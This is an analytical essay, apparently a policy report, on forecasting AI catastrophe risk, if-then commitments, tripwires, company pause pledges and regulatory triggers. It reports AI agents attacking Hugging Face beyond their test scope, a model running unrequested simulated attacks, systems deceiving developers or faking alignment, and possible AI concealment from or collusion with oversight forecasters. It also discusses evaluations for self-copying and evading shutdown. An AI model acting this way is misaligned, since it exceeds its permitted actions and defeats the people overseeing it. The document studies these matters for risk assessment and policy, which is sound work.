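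People who fear a decisive catastrophe can make their view easier to check by adding dates, as *AI 2027* did. Critics could then show within a year that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. However, readers may reject the whole warning when the first date passes without the predicted event, even if the argument about superintelligence never depended on that date.

A conditional warning also leads naturally to a conditional policy of not building the system. If superintelligence is impossible or a century away, banning it would sacrifice little, because nobody could build it anyway. But regulators can't wait until a system is superintelligent to stop it, so they would have to start the ban at some weaker system and give up whatever good it could have done. They can't determine how much weaker that system should be from a warning about superintelligence alone.

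## Early indicators that link scenarios to probabilities

A government that has read five scenarios about AI still doesn't know which is coming true, and a forecast for 2050 gives it nothing to watch in the meantime. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020) proposes combining the two methods. Scoblic and Tetlock write that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a one (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020).

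The joint method has four steps:

1. Planners write several contrasting scenarios and work backwards from each to the events that led there.
2. They look for events that would be likelier in one scenario than in the others.
3. They turn each event into a question with a date and a rule for settling it.
4. Forecasters answer the questions and revise their answers as news arrives, while planners watch which scenario the answers favour.

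A rising forecast can point towards a scenario months before the event happens. Planners write clusters of forecasting questions because one is rarely enough. Treasurers Roundtable's slides on the method, *Strategic Foresight* (2021), add that each question must pass a "Clairvoyance Test". Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. For example, "Will I fall in love?" fails, but a question about marrying a named person within a year passes.

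Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried an early version of this for AI at a two-day workshop in spring 2023. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, differing in how suddenly AI improves, whether one developer or several lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts named developments that could push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these, chose about twenty, and wrote forecasting questions about them and about policies that might affect them. For example, the median forecast of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. About 20 people took part and each question received five or six forecasts on average, so one or two people could account for a gap of that size.

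One group at the workshop also wrote a scenario in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians, and the scandal leads to an international pause. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but it would probably have done so in the other three scenarios too, so the release is hardly evidence that a pause is coming. The scenario also assumes that China still has no model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins. Chinese companies passed that level long ago, which counts against this scenario.

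### What makes an indicator informative

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and an indicator appears in 80% of the paths that end in catastrophe and 40% of the safe ones. The overall chance of seeing it is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 42%.

If the indicator appears, the estimate should rise to 0.04/0.42, or 9.5%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to 0.01/0.58, or 1.7%.

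How much the estimate rises depends on the ratio of the 80% to the 40%. The forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 19, and an indicator that is twice as likely on the catastrophic paths doubles them to 2 to 19. An indicator that is equally likely on both kinds of path leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it is. If AI outperforms the best mathematicians in every future, safe or not, seeing it do so should leave the estimate at 5%.

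The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the original 5%, so a forecaster can't coherently expect to become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%.

Now take a rarer indicator that appears in 10% of catastrophic paths and 1% of safe ones. Seeing it would raise the estimate from 5% to 34%, but there is only a 1.5% chance of that, and its absence lowers the estimate only to 4.6%. To compare it with the common indicator, forecasters need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy,

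H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when the answer is certain and highest at 50%. If the estimate is now P, and would become P₁ if the indicator appears (with probability c) and P₀ if it doesn't, the indicator is expected to remove this share of the uncertainty:

1 − [c × H(P₁) + (1 − c) × H(P₀)] / H(P).

The common indicator removes 8% and the rare one 3%, so the common one is the better choice for an office that can watch only one, even though the rare one would cause far more alarm.

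### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to search for good questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change their estimate. A conditional tree diagrams these events, with a branch for each event happening or not and a revised estimate at the end of each branch.

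The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk at 0.25%, examined 13 of them in detail, along with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Eleven experts, who on average put the risk at 16.8%, each answered a few of the questions. The table gives the average share of each group's uncertainty that a question would remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
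|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people in a country from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system because it has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence, by 2050 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

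For superforecasters, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period. The comparison favors the interview questions because the team chose most of the 13 for doing well in a quick screening, partly by the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. The result shows that looking for informative questions is worthwhile, but not that interviews are the best way to find them.

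The score of an individual question can also depend heavily on one respondent. One forecaster who would learn a lot from the answer to the question about voting and travel did much to raise its score, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from the answer. For experts, questions about 2050 or 2070 removed an average of 5.9% of the uncertainty, compared with only 0.63% for questions about 2030, so the most informative answers may come too late to be much use.

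McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track AI's capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals. Fifteen of the 21 experts named indicators about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and ten named concrete harms. But the superforecasters gave their third-highest score, 1.68%, to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, so the evidence against tracking financial signals is weak. Since August 2024, anyone has been able to use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast four of the best indicators and estimate the risk of near-extinction conditional on each.

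### Looking for a question that both sides accept

An indicator is especially useful if it would change the minds of people on both sides of a disagreement about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such indicators in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants argued online and in moderated video calls, and produced about 250 ideas for indicators with the researchers' help. The team turned 33 of these into forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and four into longer ones.

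The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so after seeing governments and the public take AI more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments.

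The question that the researchers expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. The table shows estimates from the pair of participants for whom the question's effect was closest to the median across all 121 possible pairs.

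| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and the worried participant gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the gap under each outcome by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points. For this pair, the gap narrows if evaluators find nothing, because the worried participant becomes less worried, and widens if they find the abilities.

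Other questions mattered to only one side. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. Several much-discussed events, including US economic growth averaging 4% a year and a law requiring tests before release, would not change the estimate of the median member of either group. One explanation, from *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so an event central to one person's model may have no place in another's.

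The two groups also disagreed about what will happen long after 2030, which no question for that year could cover. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Many sceptics thus expect serious trouble eventually, and six years without it would hardly test that view.

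### Evidence about speed and evidence about danger

METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, is probably the most closely watched indicator of AI progress. In April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long that horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year remaining.

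The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete at this success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. If that pace continued, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

METR might not be able to confirm it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and it doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra by early October. When models can complete almost every task in a test, the results no longer clearly separate a strong model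 from a much stronger one, just when the difference may matter most.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has more room to rise. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The AI forecasters in AIRO, the institute's automated risk outlook, forecast 176 by March 2027, a slightly faster pace. Because they already expect 176, that score would give them little reason to change their risk estimates, while 170 or 185 would give them more.

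Time horizons and capability scores are evidence of how fast AI is progressing. Speed matters for risk because fast progress leaves less time for safety research and laws, and LEAP's experts give higher risks if progress is rapid. But many good futures also involve fast progress. Forecasters can easily count the same speed more than once. Suppose that time horizons, capability scores and AI revenue are each twice as likely to be high on catastrophic paths as on other paths. If the three were independent on each kind of path, seeing all of them high would raise a 5% estimate to about 30%. If they all reflect the same speed, the estimate should rise only to about 9.5%.

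Evidence about danger has to distinguish dangerous futures from safe ones in which AI is equally capable. One example would be whether AI systems accept correction when they could resist it. The METR question from the adversarial collaboration only partly does this, because it is about what models can do, and a model might be able to copy itself but never try.

Serious incidents can show what AI systems do in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was outside the scope of their test. This attack is more direct evidence of danger than a high test score. How much it should raise an estimate of risk depends on how often such a break-in would happen in a future that turns out well, for instance because companies learn from it and secure their tests. The rate of incidents per agent is a better indicator than a simple count, because if companies run ten times as many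 agents, incidents may become ten times as common even though each agent is as safe as before.

Incidents can even make people less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for forecasts with and without two AI disasters by 2030, the later one deadlier. When participants took more time to answer, the disasters raised the sceptics' median from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the worried group's median was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. When the worried group answered quickly, its medians were 37% and 23%. On reflection, they may have decided that such deaths would force governments to act. With only 11 people in the group, the reversal could also be noise.

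### Conditional forecasts and causes

In the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO forecasts, high capability scores in March 2027 are associated with 1.42 times the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but this doesn't show that holding the scores down would reduce that risk.

An invented example produces the same factor even though the score has no effect on the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are in a reckless race. The chance of catastrophe by 2030 is 0.8% if they are and 0.14% if they aren't, so the overall risk is 0.47%. A high score has a 40% chance of appearing if there is a race and a 10% chance if there isn't. After a high score, the chance that there is a race rises to 0.2/0.25, or 80%, and the risk becomes

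0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 0.14% = 0.67%,

which is 1.42 times the original figure. All of the extra risk comes from the race. If the regulator kept the score low by delaying one model and did nothing about the race, the risk would stay at 0.47%.

The high score is still a useful warning in this example because it means a race is probably under way. An indicator only has to correlate with danger, although a policy to reduce that danger has to act on a cause. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal.

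Forecasts of risk conditional on a policy can rise even if the policy itself reduces the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations in the United States. The rules might reduce the risk, but Congress may pass them only because something alarming has happened, so a forecaster could reasonably be more worried after hearing of them. One participant would have become less worried after a year of economic growth above 15%, because growth that fast would mean that superhuman AI had probably arrived and that people had survived the year.

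Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating how the condition comes about. "If the best score in March 2027 is below 170" could be met because of a failed training run, a recession or a treaty. "If regulators delay the next leading model by six months, and companies otherwise carry on as planned" is closer to the decision a regulator faces. AIRO's white paper includes preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies, but a country that adopts a strict policy probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't. A forecaster who fails to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the policy will overestimate or underestimate what the policy does.

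People also find conditional forecasts difficult. In the conditional trees study, forecasters' first answers often implied that extinction was less likely than extinction and an indicator happening together. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new risk estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they had predicted. If someone said that an event would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but found a reason to stay at 0.1% after it happened, their conditional forecast would have been a poor guide to their own beliefs.

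## Milestones in advocacy and policy

Campaigners can use forecasters' early indicators to predict what AI will do next, then ask governments to agree on a response and hold them to it if the prediction comes true. Several AI companies have based their safety policies on a similar idea.

### Campaigning step by step

A campaigner who warns only of extinction has no forecasting record to judge, but predicting smaller milestones soon creates one, good or bad. Suppose a legislator thinks a campaigner is as likely to understand AI well as badly, and expects 80% of the campaigner's predictions to come true in the first case and 40% in the second. If three of the first four come true, the probability that the campaigner understands AI well rises from 50% to 73%. If only one does, it falls to 7%. *AI 2027* ran this risk because it dated the events in its storyline, and critics could soon show that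 it was too fast. Even a good record may show only that a campaigner understands how quickly AI is improving, so the legislator still has to ask how the milestones relate to danger.

Milestones also let a campaigner start with a small request. The campaigner might propose requiring incident reports once AI agents break out of a test, outside inspectors once breakouts become frequent, and limits on training once AI does most AI research. A legislator who thinks AI will never do most AI research can accept all three measures, because they expect only the first ones to take effect.

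People often explain a milestone away once AI has passed it. A 2025 argument for "retroactive if-then commitments" is meant to prevent this. An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if an AI system reaches a stated capability. AI companies had published no such promises in 2020, so the argument is based on what they would have promised then. They might have agreed to pause if AI systems seemed to deceive people or to fake agreement with their developers' aims. AI systems have since done such things or come close, so on this view companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the safeguards are working. It hardly matters, according to the argument, whether AI has met every condition exactly, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

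This is a fair challenge to people who have just got used to bad behaviour. But anyone who writes the 2020 list today knows which steps AI has passed and can leave out the others. Some actual early proposals were far too strict, like the 2023 proposal for tough rules on any model trained with 10²³ calculations. People may also have good reasons to change their minds. Someone in 2020 might have assumed that an AI able to deceive its developers would be close to taking over, and several years of deceptive systems that people could still control are evidence against that. It would be better to write the commitment before AI reaches the milestone and include the evidence that would justify dropping it. Other people could then tell whether a company that dropped it had learned something or was making excuses.

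A policy request based on the latest milestone may also be too modest. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months and a law takes two years to pass, the law will apply to systems that can complete tasks 64 times as long as the systems that prompted it could. Campaigners can allow for this by asking for measures suited to the AI they expect in two years. But legislators would then have to trust a forecast, which the use of milestones was supposed to avoid.

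### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI workers began a large campaign, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The letter focuses on one milestone, the automation of AI research, which leading companies believe could be close. The signatories ask the US government to help develop tools for pacing this work, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

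The blogger TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction persuaded people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, describes a "deadly race" and believes people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter therefore shows that many senior people are worried, but it does not show what most employees think.

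Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft. He said that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others above 90%, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed like that would be closed immediately. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", which could mean stopping today's agents from hacking companies or stopping later ones from replacing humanity. TheZvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

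The letter also doesn't specify a capability at which pacing should start, so its supporters can't use it later to show that the time has come. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, adds that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

Other critics suspected that the signatories wanted rules that would keep out competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products are. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that he believes the other signatories he knows are sincere. This is some evidence about their motives, but they could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

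Five weeks later, the main sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called recent incidents a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement went further than the letter's request for tools for possible later use, although the incidents probably had at least as much to do with this as the letter did.

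Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals while the danger remains almost as great.

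### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. His main example is an AI system that could advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has five parts:

- Tripwire: the capability that brings the commitment into force. Here, the AI can guide someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10%, for a person with perhaps $50,000 and six months.
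- Test: a way to find out whether an AI system has the capability or is close to it.
- Safeguards: the developer may release the system only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.
- Deadline: the safeguards must be ready by the time the system has the capability. If they aren't, the developer must not release or even store it, which in practice means pausing development when tests show that the tripwire is near.
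- Verification: someone checks that the developer ran the tests properly and kept its promise.

Ideally, researchers would ask amateurs to make a weapon with the AI system's help and compare them with amateurs who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI in an online chat, to find out where advice helps most. The simplest option is to ask the AI questions about biology and chemistry. If it does badly, it is probably far from the tripwire, but if it does well, the developer has learned little.

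Even a good experiment can leave the answer unclear. Suppose that 40 amateurs try the harmless task with the AI's help and six succeed. That 15% success rate is above the 10% tripwire, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 10%, the developer would need a result like no successes among 29 amateurs, which would have only a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of happening if the true rate were 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a buffer by adding safeguards when a system comes near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

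Testers can underestimate or overestimate an AI system's abilities. The system may do better with different prompts, extra training or more tools than the testers gave it, or it may do well only because it has memorised similar tasks from the internet. Safeguards need tests too, since users keep finding ways around AI systems' refusals. Karnofsky suggests that an independent team should try to get dangerous advice from the system and approve the safeguards only if the team can't get any.

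Verification was the least developed part. In 2024 companies mostly planned to inform their boards and commission outside audits. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary promises would lead to industry standards, and that regulation might follow after about two years. Two years later, progress has been partial. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, but the companies still write those frameworks themselves. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

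Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit some dangers better than others. They work best when people can name a capability in advance and prevention is possible. They are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, such as the slow weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes, because no single capability marks when to act.

### How Karnofsky chose his tripwires

Companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out five criteria:

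- There is a plausible account of how the capability could harm society.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap one is enough, companies should simply adopt it now.
- The possible damage is very high, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability could arrive fairly soon.

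The third criterion takes into account how people would respond. AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would notice the first wave of fraud and improve their defences before the losses became catastrophic.

Karnofsky arrived at six candidates. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for moderately resourced state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks. One is raising a moderately resourced state to the level of the best intelligence services, and the other is greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws. The fifth is a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's minds, which researchers could measure as the cost per vote changed. The sixth is AI that can do the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

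Karnofsky pairs each candidate tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For cyberattacks, specialists like those in a mid-level state programme would use the AI to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. If the AI succeeds at the limit eval, no harder test is available to show that it is safe, so he thinks the developer should assume the AI may have crossed the tripwire.

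The choice of tripwires involved a lot of judgement. Karnofsky talked to company staff, the US and British AI safety institutes and other experts, and made rough estimates of the damage with colleagues, but none of this had led to a detailed public study by the time he wrote. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so readers have reason to want other people to check the list. He thought the evidence of very high damage was probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others. Cyberattacks later became the first area in which OpenAI declared that a model had reached its highest level of concern.

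### What companies did at their thresholds

In 2024, the policies of three leading AI companies mentioned pausing development. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' capabilities. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development on hold or take other protective steps. OpenAI's framework had four levels of risk and barred further development of any model that remained at the highest, Critical, after safeguards were applied.

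Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The reasoning resembles an "escape clause" that Karnofsky discussed in 2024, which would release a company from its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. If five companies are about equally advanced and one pauses, the other four can still build the dangerous system, and the most cautious company may lose influence over the others.

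Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). This reading is reasonable because a company with a large lead can pause without falling behind, so it needs a promise mainly when its rivals are close, which is when the exception applies. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the leading company was at most two months ahead at the end of 2025. If that is typical, the exception could apply most of the time. Karnofsky himself had warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

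Voluntary pauses continued in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach. In August, it also stopped internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical capability threshold for cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). This is close to the buffer Karnofsky recommended.

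On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's case for the release depends on these restrictions.

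The release did not necessarily break even the original rule, which applied to the risk that remained after safeguards and belonged to a version of the framework that OpenAI replaced in 2025. A critic can still object that many readers would have understood "Critical" to mean that the company would stop, and that OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Refusals protect mainly against dangerous users, and Astra may be dangerous in other ways. In British government tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The released version has those filters, so its rate may be much lower, but the result is a reason to test what a model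 does unprompted as well as what it will help people do.

In late June, OpenAI judged that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. Less than ten weeks later, Astra was above the threshold. A regulator who started writing rules when Sol came out would almost certainly have been too late.

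### Four kinds of trigger

Governments could use triggers other than capability tests. The main candidates differ in how early they take effect, how easy they are to measure and how easily companies can evade them.

| Trigger | How early it acts | How easy it is to measure | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Easy, from the number of chips and hours | Use more efficient methods, or more computing power after training |
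| Tested capability | During or after training, usually before release | Hard, and harder as AI outgrows the tests | Test half-heartedly, or use the model internally first |
| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Easy once somebody reports them | Avoid looking for incidents, or keep them secret |
| Forecasts | Possibly months before the capability appears | Easy to read, but very hard to validate for rare disasters | Hide information from the forecasters |

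The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company knows this figure in advance and can't easily dispute it, but the figure becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a company could match a model at the threshold two years later with a ninth of the calculations. Many recent models also do much of their computing while they answer a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

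Incidents are the most direct evidence, but they come later than other evidence, and regulators may never hear of them. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack by its agents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But if a report automatically led to a costly pause, companies would have a strong reason not to investigate odd behaviour closely. Milder consequences for companies that report promptly would reduce this problem.

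These triggers have different weaknesses, so they work better together. A government could use computing power to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. Incident reports would reveal dangers that the tests had missed. None of this would help much if the dangerous change happened inside a company before anyone had tested for it.

### Regulating on forecasts

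The economist Jason Abaluck proposes a trigger for that case in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He argues that a tested capability may be a poor sign of danger, or may appear only after some unmeasured ability has already made AI dangerous. For instance, a company's models might start to improve one another quickly while outside testers were still examining the previous release.

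The proposal works as follows:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several AI forecasters, based on models from different developers.
2. The forecasters can read, but not change, the code, training records and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each forecaster independently estimates the chance of specified disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the company carries on as planned.
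4. If the estimates pass a fixed level, the company must pause while people carry out a thorough audit.
5. The company may resume once the estimated risk of resuming has stayed low for a set period.

The questions have to be as precise as those in a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. The forecasters estimate the chance that at least a million people will die by June 2029 in an incident in which the model played a substantial part.

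The condition in the third step keeps forecasters from giving a low probability just because they expect the regulator to intervene. Abaluck acknowledges that a high probability shows only that some action is needed, not which one.

The system would have to beat human forecasters before any regulator relied on it. Disasters are too rare to score its forecasts against, so Abaluck would test it on related but more frequent events, such as release dates, security failures and the results of unreleased models. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model sped up the training of a small AI system 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. Forecasters with access to the companies' records could try to predict the figure for the next model, which would show whether that access helps. This test would not show whether a 1% forecast of a million deaths should have been 0.1%,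 and the decision to pause could depend on that difference.

Abaluck does not specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, but says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would be far too high. He suggests that the regulator might consider only the largest risk. Under that rule, if the limit were 1% and ten independent disasters each had a 0.9% chance, the company could continue, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be 8.6%.

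Random variation could also cause false alarms, since AI forecasters give somewhat different answers when asked the same question again. Suppose the true estimate stays just below the limit, and each weekly reading has a 3% chance of going over it by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 79%. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that to about 4%, but confirming a real rise above the limit would take an extra week.

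Companies would have good reasons to hide information from the forecasters, and AI systems might do so on their own or even try to make a deal with the forecasters. Abaluck would keep secret which models act as forecasters, run them without any outside connection, and penalise concealment severely, in some cases as a crime. He doesn't expect these measures to work every time. A human audit team with the same access could limit the damage when they fail, and such access would be worth having even if the forecasts were poor.

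### Thresholds for automated AI research

IFP's proposal applies the if-then idea to the milestone in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would consult companies and outside evaluators to set thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company passed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power to other work, such as making existing AI more widely available or researching how to make further automation safer. Under the proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

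IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center and doesn't claim that current automation justifies using them. The evidence so far is mixed. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP wants the plan ready anyway, because an alarming event could otherwise push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

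A threshold should appeal to people who disagree about the future, because someone who expects automated research to change little can accept one that they think no company will reach. The hardest work is still to set the threshold and notice when a company has passed it, because most of the information needed is inside the companies. IFP therefore also recommends that companies publish figures such as how much research they delegate to AI and how often people check it.

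### Whether a government will restrict a release

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less reason to act if companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

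The US directive of 12 June, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because it restricted two Anthropic models that had already been released. The German broadcaster DW later reported that the US government had eased these restrictions.

A closer case followed within two weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports the request and describes it as the first of its kind to an American company before a release. OpenAI agreed and later released the model more widely, but it objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default. An executive order of 2 June had required agencies to design a system for vetting models before release, but that system did not exist yet.

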